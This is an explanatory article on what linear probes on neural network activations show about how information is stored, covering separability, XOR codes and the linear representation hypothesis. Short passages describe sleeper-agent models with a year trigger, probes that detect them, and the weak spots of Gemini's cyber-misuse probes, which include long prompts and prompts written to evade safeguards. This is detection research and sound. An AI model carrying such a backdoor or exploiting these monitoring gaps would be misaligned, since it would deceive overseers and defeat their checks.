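# What a successful linear probe shows about how a neural network stores information

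## Activations, linear probes and linear separability

A linear probe is a small statistical model that predicts a property of a neural network's input, such as a word's part of speech, from a weighted sum of the numbers inside the network. Training the probe does not change the network. Between 2016 and 2019, many researchers used probes to find which layers of a language network carried information about syntactic categories, semantic roles or the length of a sentence. Researchers have since probed for a wider range of properties. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list studies that recovered the position on an Othello board, the latitude and longitude of places and the release dates of books. Researchers often conclude from such results that the network stores the property as a variable in its own right, but others dispute this inference.

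### Layers and activation vectors

A neural network computes in stages, called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms many weighted sums of them, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum (often one that turns negative numbers into zero). The results form a new list, which is the input to the next layer. Each entry in the new list is the output of one unit, or neuron. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, so only the numbers passing through the network differ from one input to the next.

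The list of numbers that a layer produces for one input is its activation vector, and its length varies widely. In the image classifier ResNet-50, the last stages output 2,048 numbers for each cell of a 7-by-7 grid laid over the picture. In Inception v3, also an image classifier, the first layers output a few million numbers in total. Alain and Bengio (2016) probed both networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, but first had to shrink the vectors. They pooled over the grid for ResNet-50 and kept a random subset of the numbers for Inception v3.

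Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces one activation vector per token. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the residual stream as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to. Researchers often attach probes to it.

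### Directions, dot products and hyperplanes

An activation vector with d entries is a point in a space of d dimensions. The ideas that matter for probing can be drawn in two dimensions, even though nobody can picture 2,048.

A layer with two neurons turns each input into a point on a plane, with the first neuron's output as the horizontal coordinate and the second's as the vertical one. An input with outputs 2 and 1 becomes the point (2, 1). A direction is an arrow from the origin. Its length doesn't matter, so it is convenient to set it to one, as in w = (0.6, 0.8). To compute the dot product of w with a point h, written w·h, we multiply their matching entries and add the results. For the point (2, 1), this gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The dot product is how far along the arrow's line the point lies, measured from the origin to where a perpendicular from the point meets the line.

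The point (0, 2.5) also has a dot product of 2 with the arrow. All the points with this dot product lie on a straight line perpendicular to the arrow. A dot product therefore gives a point's position along the arrow's direction but not its position perpendicular to it.

That perpendicular line is the two-dimensional case of a hyperplane, a flat boundary with one dimension fewer than the space around it. In three dimensions, a hyperplane is a plane. The equation w·h + b = 0 describes a hyperplane, where w sets the direction the boundary faces and changing the number b shifts it without turning it. A subspace is the set of all points reachable from the origin by scaling and adding a chosen set of directions. One direction gives a line through the origin, and two directions that do not lie along the same line give a plane.

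In some language networks, the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" is roughly the same as the difference between those for "man" and "woman". This is one reason to expect a direction to carry meaning, and Lee and colleagues trace much of the interest in linear representations to this finding from 2013. They also report that the pattern is uneven. GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

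Two classes of points are linearly separable if a hyperplane can divide them, that is, if some vector w and number b make w·h + b positive for every point in one class and negative for every point in the other. For a finite set of points on paper, two classes are separable exactly when rubber bands stretched around each class enclose regions that do not touch. If one diagonal pair of a square's corners is in class A and the other pair is in class B, the bands lie along the diagonals, which cross, so no straight line separates the classes. Of the 16 ways to divide a square's corners between two labels, 14 are separable. For the eight corners of a cube, only 104 of the 256 ways are separable.

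Linear separability is a property of a particular set of points. Researchers usually also want to know whether a boundary that fits those points will correctly classify new ones. If it does, the variable is linearly readable, which is what the procedure for training a probe is meant to test.

### How to make a probe

The researcher freezes the weights of a trained network and trains only the probe's weights, so the probe's errors never change the network. Alain and Bengio, who introduced the name "probe" for these classifiers, compare them to thermometers placed at many points in the network.

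To build the probe's dataset, the researcher runs a few hundred to many thousand inputs through the network, records the activation vector at a chosen layer for each, and pairs it with a label such as noun or verb, harmful or harmless, or a latitude in degrees. The labels come from outside the network, from annotators, databases or another model. If a label applies to a whole text rather than a single token, the probe needs a way to combine information across tokens. The simplest is to score each token separately and average the scores. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) define their simplest linear probe this way in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*.

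For a property with a fixed set of classes, the probe computes softmax(Wh + b). The matrix W has one row per class, and each row is a direction in activation space. The score for a class is the dot product of its row with h, plus its entry in b. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Fitting the probe means choosing W and b to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p over the training examples, where p is the probability the probe assigns to the correct label. This problem is convex, so every local minimum is also a global minimum.

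For a numerical property, such as a year or a latitude, probes usually use ridge regression. The prediction is w·h + b, and fitting minimises the squared error plus a penalty λ‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The penalty discourages large weights, which tend to fit chance patterns in the training data. Classifiers often use a similar penalty.

The strength of the penalty must be chosen without using the test data. *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (2026), which probes networks that process brain scans, splits the examples into three parts. The probes learn their weights on the training part, at nine penalty strengths for classification and ten for regression. The validation part is used to choose the strength, and the chosen probe is then tested on the third part without refitting. The inputs are also rescaled using averages from the training part alone. *World Properties without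 World Models* (2026), which fits ridge probes for place and time, instead chooses the strength by cross-validation inside the training set, predicting each example from a fit to the others. Both procedures keep test inputs from influencing the probe and inflating its score.

Another way to find the probe's direction, which needs no optimiser, is to average the activation vectors of each class and subtract one average from the other.

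### A probe on three numbers

Suppose a layer has three neurons and the property is whether a word is a noun or a verb. The numbers below are invented. The first four words are for training and the last four are held out.

| Word | Label | Activation vector h | Score w·h |
|---|---|---|---|
| river | noun | (3, 2, 1) | 1 |
| bread | noun | (1, 0, 2) | 1 |
| sing | verb | (2, 3, 1) | −1 |
| eat | verb | (0, 1, 2) | −1 |
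| spoon | noun | (4, 2, 1) | 2 |
| garden | noun | (2, 2.5, 0) | −0.5 |
| carry | verb | (1, 3, 2) | −2 |
| listen | verb | (0, 1, 1) | −1 |

No single neuron separates the nouns from the verbs in the training words. The first neuron's output is 3 and 1 for the nouns and 2 and 0 for the verbs, so any cut-off misclassifies at least one word. The same is true of the second neuron, and the third takes identical values for both classes. But the first neuron's output minus the second's is 1 for both nouns and −1 for both verbs. Fitting a penalised classifier to these four words gives weights in the proportion 1 : −1 : 0 and an offset of zero. The scores in the table use w = (1, −1, 0). The boundary is the plane where the first two outputs are equal.

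With two classes, softmax reduces to 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the score. A score of 1 becomes a probability of about 0.73 that the word is a noun. Doubling the weights would raise this to 0.88 and lower the cross-entropy on all four training words. On separable data, every further doubling would lower the cross-entropy again, so the weights would grow without limit if there were no penalty.

On the held-out words the probe gets three out of four right. It takes "garden" for a verb.

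### Scores, and probes that are not linear

Accuracy is the share of held-out inputs that the probe classifies correctly, here 75%. It means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of a constant guess. If nine words in ten are nouns, a probe that always predicts "noun" is 90% accurate.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the example, the direction ranks both held-out nouns above both held-out verbs, so AUROC is 1 even though the misplaced cut-off causes a mistake.

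R² measures how well a probe predicts a numerical property. It is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe no better than guessing the average scores 0, and a bad probe can score below 0 on new data.

Probes can reach very high scores with very little fitting, as in a case that Barez and colleagues recount. MacDiarmid and colleagues studied "sleeper agents", language models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt, such as the year 2024 in place of 2023. They took a model's activations on a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", once with the answer yes and once with the answer no, and used the difference of means as a direction. Projecting new activations onto this direction detected the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 99%, although the data used to compute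 it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that the triggered and untriggered activations lie so far apart that many directions would separate them.

A multilayer, or MLP, probe puts one or more nonlinear layers between the activation vector and the final score. Its boundary can bend, so it can separate the diagonal corners of the square, which no linear probe can do. Some recent probes also keep a memory of earlier tokens. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at the company Reflection AI, which has about 350,000 trainable weights and updates a running summary as a conversation unfolds. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages in test conversations, compared with 72.7% for a separate language model reading the text, when both were set to flag at most 5% of harmless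 validation conversations. Because these more flexible probes do more of the computing themselves, their success is harder to credit to how the network arranges the information.

### From a good score to a separate variable

When a linear probe predicts a property well on held-out inputs, researchers may conclude that the network stores the property as a separate variable, with its own direction or subspace and a reading that does not depend on the values of other variables. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) describes much the same habit, in which researchers train a probe, see a high R² and declare the variable "represented". The paper presents this test as too permissive.

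If a property has its own direction in the network's activations, an engineer may be able to change it without disturbing other properties, and a probe trained on one kind of text has a fair chance of working on another. Both are much less likely if the probe relies on a mix of cues that happened to accompany the property in the training data.

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed probes that read Gemini's activations and flag prompts asking for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that the company has since deployed. These probes need little extra computation, because the model computes its activations anyway. A system that combined a probe with a second language model, and consulted that model on fewer than 10% of prompts, missed fewer attacks than the second model did alone. But probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, partly because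 averaging over the tokens of a long document dilutes a short harmful passage. A design that kept only the highest-scoring tokens did better, though conversations over several turns and prompts written to get around a model's safeguards remained difficult. A probe that had found a separate variable for requests for an attack ought to give much the same reading whatever the prompt's length or wording.

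## What it means to store a variable separately

Researchers who say that a network "linearly represents" a variable do not all mean the same thing. Take the variable "this text is in French". The phrase may mean that

- the variable is linearly readable;
- the variable has a direction, along which the activations shift when an English text becomes a French one;
- the activation vector is a sum, to which this variable adds one contribution and every other variable adds its own;
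- the variable's reading stays the same whatever values other variables take, for example whether the text is about cooking or law;
- a few identifiable neurons carry the variable.

A probe's score is direct evidence only about whether a variable can be read linearly. The other claims need further evidence, because it is easy to build codes for which some of them are true and others are false.

### Two bits in three codes

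Suppose a layer records two bits, a and b, each either 1 or −1. Their product ab is 1 when the bits agree and −1 when they differ. Telling the two cases apart is the exclusive-or problem, or XOR. A code is a rule that assigns an activation vector to each combination of bits. Code A is (a, b), code B is (a, b, ab) and code C is (b, ab).

| a | b | Code A | Code B | Code C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1) |
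| 1 | −1 | (1, −1) | (1, −1, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | 1 | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| −1 | −1 | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| What a linear probe can read | | a and b, but not XOR | every labelling | b and XOR, but not a |

The four vectors of code A are the corners of a square. One neuron gives a and the other gives b, so a linear probe can read both. It cannot read whether a and b agree, because the vectors where they agree lie on one diagonal and those where they differ lie on the other, and no straight line separates the two pairs. The same problem arises in the neuroscience paper *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, where the rewarded direction in a navigation task depends on the XOR of two cues. A linear decoder cannot recover that direction from cells that each respond to one cue.

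Code B has a third neuron for the product ab, so a linear probe can read any labelling of the four combinations. Any function of two bits can be written as c₀ + c₁a + c₂b + c₃ab, because four constants are enough to match four values, and this is a weighted sum of the three neurons plus an offset. For instance, (1 + a + b + ab)/4 equals 1 when both bits are 1 and equals 0 otherwise, which would also be the output of a neuron reserved for that combination. Four such neurons, one per combination, make a lookup table. The four vectors are equally far apart in both the lookup table and code B, so a shift, a rotation and a change of scale turn one code into the other.

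The lookup table has no neuron for a, but a linear probe reads a from it perfectly by adding the outputs of the two neurons for a = 1 and subtracting those of the other two. In *Distributed Representations* (2023), Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic imagines a similar layer, with one neuron for each pair of shape and colour. A linear probe for "red" would succeed on this layer, but Olah does not think the layer has a "red" feature.

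Code C has the same four points as code A, arranged in a square, but with different labels. The two points with a = 1 lie on one diagonal and the two with a = −1 on the other, so no linear probe can read a. The neurons still carry the information about a, because multiplying them gives b × ab = a, and a multilayer probe could learn to do this. Code C is an entangled code for a, meaning that a can be recovered only from its joint pattern with other variables.

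Codes in which almost everything is readable do occur in practice. Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024), in *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, recorded neurons in the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys during a task with eight conditions. Eight conditions can be split into equal halves in 35 ways, and only four of these splits were variables of the task, such as the rule in force or the shape of the cue. In one monkey, linear decoders could read almost all 35 splits while the cue was on the screen, but far fewer could be read in conditions the decoder had not been trained on.

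The balance can also shift with learning. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) followed two macaques as they learned that a reward depended on the XOR of a colour and a shape. Early in training, the researchers could decode colour, shape and XOR, as in code B. By the last stage, colour and shape had become harder to decode, but XOR had not.

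Language models seem to be partly like this. *Compressed Computation* (2025) cites a finding by Marks that directions for the XOR of two features are common in them. In the small network that the paper analyses, a probe can read both a single feature and an XOR, but it needs much larger weights for the XOR. A penalty on large weights would therefore tend to steer a probe towards the single feature. Similarly, a probe on the code (a, b, 0.1ab) has to give the third neuron a weight of 10 to recover the product. Scaling that neuron down to zero turns code B into code A, so there is a continuous range between them. *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* (2024) explores a similar range, in which four clusters of inputs go from being equally far apart to forming the corners of a square.

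### Features, directions and neurons

Most of this literature starts from the definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). The paper uses "feature" for roughly what probing studies call a variable, and distinguishes several properties that a network's activations may have.

Decomposability means that one can describe the activations in terms of features whose meaning does not depend on the values of other features. Linearity means that each feature i has a direction Wᵢ, and that the activation vector is

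x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

where xᵢ is the value of feature i on the current input. Basis alignment means that each Wᵢ has a single non-zero entry, so that each feature has a neuron to itself. Elhage and colleagues expect decomposability and linearity to be widespread, and basis alignment to hold only sometimes. The linearity concerns the step from features to activations. The features themselves are almost always complicated, nonlinear functions of the input.

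A code of this form is called an additive code. Code A is additive in a and b because it equals a(1, 0) + b(0, 1). Changing a from −1 to 1 moves the activation vector by (2, 0), whatever b is. Codes B and C are not additive in a and b, because the effect of the same change depends on b. In code B, the change moves the vector by (2, 0, 2) when b is 1 and by (2, 0, −2) when b is −1. In code C, it moves the vector by (0, 2) when b is 1 and by (0, −2) when b is −1.

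However, code C is additive in b and ab, and basis-aligned too. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that whether a representation is linear depends on what counts as a feature, and that they have no fully satisfactory definition of "feature". If any function of the input qualifies, ab is a feature just as a is, and so are mixtures such as "cat plus car", which they want to exclude. If features must be properties that people understand, the definition excludes any that a network has discovered but people have not. They settle on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admit that this definition is slightly circular.

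A network trained on records of the board game Othello shows how much a probe's accuracy can depend on the choice of labels. Lee and colleagues recount that linear probes distinguished white stones from black ones with only 62–75% accuracy. When the labels were "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. A stone is "mine" when its colour matches that of the player to move, so the colour, the player and "mine" are related as a, b and ab are, and the layer resembles code C. A researcher who had tried only the colour labels might have concluded that the network stored the board in a tangled form.

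Whether a variable is stored separately is a different question from which neurons carry it. Rotating code A by 45 degrees gives a layer whose neurons output (a − b)/√2 and (a + b)/√2. Each neuron responds to both bits, and neither has a simple meaning. But a still has a direction, (1, 1)/√2, and the dot product with it is exactly a. The direction for b, (−1, 1)/√2, is at right angles to it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses such a rotation, in which the neurons respond to several features but the feature directions remain orthogonal and no information is lost. The rotated code is a distributed code, one that spreads a variable over many neurons, but neither variable is entangled. In code C, a is entangled even though each neuron has a clear meaning.

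Olah calls a rotation of this kind a trivial way for a code to be distributed. He also describes a dense code that uses four neurons to represent 16 coloured shapes, just as four bits can represent 16 numbers. A linear probe cannot read most of the colours or shapes from this code. People ordinarily call both codes "distributed", but only the dense one should worry someone hoping to find separate variables.

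In some parts of a network, individual neurons have no special role. Elhage and colleagues give word embeddings and the residual stream as examples. If we applied an invertible linear transformation to the activations there and its inverse to the weights that read them, the network would compute exactly the same thing with entirely different neurons. Where the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, such a transformation would generally change the computation, and this somewhat encourages features to line up with neurons.

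In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah corrects the earlier definition of linearity, which he says conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they are mathematically linear. Mathematical linearity means that features combine by addition and that a feature contributes a longer vector in the same direction when it is present more strongly. Multidimensional features can meet both conditions. The days of the week, for example, might lie on a circle in a plane, with a different direction for each day, and the plane as a whole could still add to the contributions of other features. A separate variable may therefore have its own subspace instead of a single direction. Olah considers mathematical linearity the deeper property. He thinks most interpretability work could adapt to multidimensional features with little change, whereas a failure of addition or scaling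 would reopen many questions that researchers had thought settled.

"Of its own" can also be read more or less strictly. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) tests a strict version, the linear subspace hypothesis, which holds that one subspace contains all the information about a concept. The first neuron meets this standard for a in code A but not in code B, because deleting it from code B leaves (b, ab), which is code C, and a nonlinear probe can still recover a from that. Removing the remaining information about a would require deleting the third neuron as well, but the deleted pair (a, ab) would then also determine b. Code B therefore has a direction from which a probe can read a exactly, but no subspace that holds everything about a and nothing about b.

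### Reading a concept and changing it

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found three meanings of "linear representation" in earlier work on language models. In the subspace sense, the differences between paired words, such as "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man", all lie along one line. In the measurement sense, a linear probe can predict the concept. In the intervention sense, adding a suitable vector to the activations changes the concept in the output without changing other concepts.

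The account of "other concepts" relies on causal separability, which means that each of two concepts can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Male or female and English or French are separable because every combination has a word: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable, because a word cannot be changed from English into both languages at once.

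Park and colleagues prove that the subspace version implies the measurement version at the end of a language model, where it chooses the next word. The model has a vector λ for the text so far and a vector γ for each word it might produce. It scores each word by the dot product λ·γ and turns the scores into probabilities with softmax. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are therefore λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)). If the differences for all male–female pairs point the same way, as the subspace version requires, the dot product of λ with that direction gives the log-odds for every pair, up to a positive factor that varies with the pair.

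To intervene on the male–female concept, one adds to λ a vector that has a positive dot product with the male–female direction and a dot product of zero with the direction of every separable concept. This makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" without making French more likely relative to English. The vector generally differs from the one that measures the concept. Park and colleagues show that the two coincide under what they call the causal inner product, a way of measuring angles that makes separable concepts orthogonal. In experiments on Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, they found such directions for a variety of concepts.

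Lee and colleagues see two limits to this result. The mathematics covers only the last layer, but researchers mostly attach probes to intermediate layers. Later work has also weakened the evidence from orthogonality, because even randomly chosen concepts are nearly orthogonal in a space with thousands of dimensions.

Park and colleagues warn against equating their measuring direction with the weights of a trained probe. If French texts in the training data were disproportionately about men, the weights of a probe for French could mix language with gender, while the direction they define from word pairs would not.

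Even without such correlations, the direction used to read a variable can differ from the direction in which the variable moves the activations. Suppose the activation vector is x(1, 0) + y(0.6, 0.8), where x measures how much a text is about cats and y how happy it is. These two directions are not orthogonal, so the dot product with (1, 0) gives x + 0.6y, which mixes the two variables. The dot product with (1, −0.75) gives exactly x, because that vector is orthogonal to (0.6, 0.8). Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), who also use cats and happiness as an example in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call (1, 0) the representation vector and (1, −0.75) the probe vector. A feature can be read cleanly only if its probe vector is nearly orthogonal to the other features' representation vectors, but the representation vectors need not be orthogonal to each other.

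Garg and colleagues therefore split the hypothesis into linear representation and linear accessibility. Linear representation means that the activations are the sum of each feature times its representation vector, and linear accessibility means that a probe vector recovers each feature. Neither guarantees the other. A single neuron that outputs a + b is additive in the two bits, but an output of 0 doesn't determine which bit is 1. In code B, a is accessible although the code is not additive in a and b.

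Variables can also differ in how accessible they are. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) distinguishes between features whose values a hyperplane can separate and features whose values a weighted sum gives to within a small error on every input. If two features meet the stricter condition, two neurons in the next layer can read them off, and that layer's output then gives, to within a small error, whether both features are present and whether either is. Separability alone does not guarantee this, so a probe may classify a variable with high accuracy even though later layers could not easily use it.

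### What a testable claim has to name

Lee and colleagues report that 612 papers had used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. Their survey distinguishes a strong hypothesis, that all the features a network uses are represented as directions, from a weak one, that some are. Counterexamples already count against the strong version. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a feature that fails the test was not among the "some".

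Lee and colleagues propose replacing both with claims about one feature at a time. Each claim must name the model, the place in the network, the feature, the dataset, a measure of error and a tolerance. The feature is linearly represented there if some linear map predicts it from the activations with an average error within the tolerance. The further claim that the network uses the feature requires an intervention.

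A claim that a linear probe can read a variable from a layer needs to specify the dataset, because it can be true on one dataset and false on another. In code C, no linear probe can read a across all four combinations of a and b. But on a dataset where b is always 1, ab equals a, so a probe can read a from the second neuron.

This proposal usefully makes claims testable. But its first half carefully defines linear readability, and the variable *a* meets that definition in both code A and code B. Calling a variable "linearly represented" in this sense therefore does not imply that the network stores it separately.

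Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that even a claim about a stated model and layer may be ambiguous, because the hypothesis is a family of claims about different mathematical objects. A feature may be a displacement between activation vectors, a rule for decoding them, one term in a sum, or a subspace. Researchers making one of these claims must specify the object, how they obtain it, what they assert about it, and which changes to the activations count as mere changes of description. Those changes form a mathematical group, and a group action is the rule by which they transform the object.

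Displacements and probes change differently when a neuron's output is rescaled. Doubling the first neuron's output and halving every weight applied to it leaves the behavior of the rest of the network unchanged. The first entry of each displacement doubles, but the first entry of a probe must be halved to give the same readings. A computer stores both as lists of numbers of equal length, and researchers often compare them by the angle between them or use one in place of the other. Yao and colleagues accept such comparisons if the researcher has fixed a geometry and can defend it. Without one, even the claim that two variables have orthogonal directions is unreliable. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but after the doubling they become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are not.

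A trained network has particular weights, so the angles in its activation space are arguably facts about that network. Yao and colleagues agree, but they would want to see the same angles across several training runs before anyone treats them as more than facts about one run. This concern applies less to readability, because a suitably altered probe can still read a linearly readable variable after any invertible linear change.

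### The argument from a good score

With these distinctions in place, it is possible to write out the inference from a successful probe to a separate variable.

Premise 1: The probe's accuracy comes from the activations, not from chance or from the probe's own learning.

Premise 2: Activations allow a linear reading of a variable only if the variable has a direction or subspace of its own.

Premise 3: The variable that the probe reads is the one that the labels name.

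Conclusion: The network stores the named variable as a separate variable.

A subspace "of its own" is one whose reading does not depend on other variables. With that definition, the conclusion follows from the three premises. The three codes show how each premise can fail.

A high score makes premise 1 look more secure than it is. If a researcher labeled the four combinations in code B by tossing a coin for each, a linear probe would still fit the labels perfectly. It would also score perfectly on held-out inputs if they contained only the same four combinations. The activations distinguish the combinations, but the probe has learned which label goes with each one, and the network has no variable that corresponds to the coin tosses.

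A linear probe can read a variable that has a direction of its own, provided nothing interferes with it. Premise 2 is the converse of this safer statement, and code B in its lookup-table form is a counterexample, because a probe can read a there from neurons that each stand for a combination of a and b. How well the probe reads a depends on which values of b it was trained on, but this doesn't show when the training data covers every combination. A probe trained only on inputs with b = 1 could do no better than guess where b = −1. If only one combination is missing, its neuron is never active during training, so nothing in the training data favors giving it any weight, and the score for that combination is just the probe's offset. In code A, training on three combinations is enough to get the fourth right.

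Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) prove a version of Premise 2 with a stronger condition in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*. They require that linear readouts trained on only some combinations of concepts classify all combinations correctly, and that readouts trained on different permitted sets of combinations assign the same probabilities. For two-valued concepts and readouts trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy, they show that the code must then be additive, with orthogonal directions for different concepts. The training set can be as small as one starting combination plus one more for each concept, which for two bits means three of the four combinations.

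Uselis and colleagues found this structure only partly present in three families of image models (CLIP, SigLIP and DINO), and models with more of it did better on unseen combinations. Their theorem assumes success on every combination after training on a few. An ordinary probing score does not establish this, because the test inputs resemble the training inputs.

Premise 3 can fail even when the network stores separate variables. Suppose a layer uses code C, and b is 1 for 90% of inputs. A probe for a that reads only the second neuron is then right 90% of the time, although that neuron stores ab and no linear probe can read a on all four combinations of a and b. The equivalent mistake in Othello would be to train a probe for black stones mostly on positions with Black to move. The probe would score well and find a real direction, but that direction would represent "mine" rather than "black".

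## Why the probe is kept linear

A probe could be any program that takes an activation vector and outputs a label. Multilayer probes often score higher than linear ones because they can combine the neurons' outputs in more ways. Many researchers still prefer linear probes because they want to know how easily a property can be read from a layer, rather than whether the layer holds any trace of it.

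### Present, and easy to read

Information theory measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The entropy of a variable Y, written H(Y), is the uncertainty about it in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The mutual information between X and Y is

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

where H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X. If X settles Y completely, the mutual information equals H(Y). If X has no bearing on Y, it is zero.

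A layer works only from the output of the layer before it. By the data processing inequality, such a step cannot add information. If Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y). Alain and Bengio apply this to a network that decides whether a photograph of the savannah contains a lion. The answer carries at most one bit of information, and no layer can contain more information about it than the pixels do. They print a picture of a lion beside a hex dump, which shows the raw bytes of an image file as hexadecimal numbers. The dump holds at least as much information as the picture, but a person could quickly recognize the lion only in the picture.

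A layer can lose information and still make some of what remains easier to read. In code A, two neurons output the bits a and b, each either 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally likely. Suppose the next layer has two neurons that compute a + b and −a − b and replace negative results with zero. Its output is (2, 0) when both bits are 1, (0, 2) when both are −1, and (0, 0) when they differ. A linear probe can now read whether the bits agree, because the two outputs add up to 2 if they do and to 0 if they don't. No linear probe could do this on code A. But the new layer no longer distinguishes (1, −1) from (−1, 1), so the information about the pair drops from 2 bits to 1.5.

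Alain and Bengio note that the final step of a deep classifier is itself a linear classifier, so training pushes the last hidden layer to make the classes linearly separable. They used probes to see how separability develops in the earlier layers, where the training objective does not require it.

Their ResNet-50 had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. A probe on the raw pixels got 99% of the validation images wrong. After the first of the network's 16 blocks the error was 94%, and after the last it was 31%. It fell at every block but one, where the network shrinks its image grid and the error rose from 76% to 77%. The comparison somewhat favours the deeper blocks, since after pooling the probe on the first block had 256 inputs and the probe on the last had 2,048. This probably doesn't account for the whole drop, because the error also fell steadily between blocks of equal size.

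Researchers placed a probe before and after almost every operation in a small network for recognising handwritten digits. Before training, when the weights were still random, the probe's error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers. Most of that drop came at the first operation that turns negative numbers into zero. After training, the error fell at nearly every layer. Random nonlinear functions can therefore make a property easier to read, so a rise in readability from one layer to the next is weak evidence that the network has learned anything about the property.

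In both experiments, the probes predicted the same classes that the network had learned to output. A language model is not trained to label parts of speech, so it is less obvious why they should be linearly readable from its layers.

Alain and Bengio also had a practical reason for avoiding multilayer probes. Fitting one is not a convex problem, so the probe's score may depend on which local minimum the optimiser reaches.

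### What the next layer can pick up

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of a layer's outputs, which is also the first thing a neuron in the next layer does. Elhage and colleagues conclude that if a feature has a direction, a neuron in the next layer can "select" it in a single step, so that the feature consistently raises or lowers that neuron's output. A feature in a nonlinear code would take more than one step to extract. On this argument, a linear probe measures roughly what the next layer can use immediately.

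Elhage and colleagues give two other reasons to expect linear codes. A neuron whose weights match some pattern responds more strongly the better the input fits, which produces a linear code without any special arrangement. Separate directions may also help a network generalise, because the way its later weights use a direction carries over to inputs far from the training examples. They accept that a network with several layers can store and retrieve information nonlinearly, but suspect that this is usually inefficient.

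When a layer stores more features than it has neurons, their directions cannot all be orthogonal, so a weighted sum that reads one feature picks up interference from others. The argument from the next layer overlooks this interference, because it assumes that a weighted sum can read any feature that has a direction. Garg and colleagues formalize this gap in a theorem. Suppose there are m features, of which at most k are active on any input. A classical result from compressed sensing shows that a number of neurons proportional to k log(m/k) is enough if the features may be read nonlinearly. The nonlinear method in that result considers all the combinations of feature values that could have produced the activations and picks the one with the smallest total magnitude.

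For linear readers, Garg and colleagues prove that the layer needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) neurons, and that a number proportional to k² log m is enough. Doubling the number of active features, k, nearly quadruples the neurons required with a linear reader, compared with roughly doubling them with a nonlinear one.

The same lower bound applies to readouts that add an offset and an activation function, as a neuron does. If interference prevents a linear probe from recovering a property, it also prevents a single neuron in the next layer from recovering it, so the bound is not a reason to use a stronger probe. However, a probe's success shows only that some weighted sum would recover the property, and the network may contain no neuron with those weights.

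### Why training might produce linear codes

The case for linear probes would be stronger if training reliably led to linear codes. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) studied a simplified model of next-token prediction in which hidden variables stand for concepts. They show that the usual training objective, softmax with cross-entropy, and the implicit bias of gradient descent together favour linear codes. Implicit bias is the tendency of gradient descent to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. Linear codes appeared when they trained on data that matched the model, and some of the theory's predictions held in Llama 2.

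This proof, like that of Park and colleagues, covers only the final layer. Lee and colleagues point out that in experiments, the clearest linear structure tends to be in the middle layers. One study they cite looked at hallucination, refusal, sycophancy and three other behaviours in a 28-layer model, and found that probes and interventions worked best at layer 15. The nonlinear codes that researchers have found were most often in the last layer. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch between theory and experiment as an open problem.

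Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, look for the explanation in the transformer's architecture. Their "Invariant Subspace Necessity" theorem makes four assumptions:

- each layer adds its output to the residual stream;
- the network passes information on through linear maps, namely the part of attention that copies content between tokens (the OV circuit) and the unembedding matrix, which converts the final vector into a score for each token;
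- the same weights apply at every token position;
- the output scores are linear in the final vector.

The theorem concerns "communicable" features. A feature is communicable if it takes the same value in at least two contexts and some weighted sum taken after one of the linear maps gives its value in every context. According to the theorem, the part of the activation vector relevant to such a feature lies in the same subspace in all contexts. The result is not limited to the last layer, because attention copies content in every layer.

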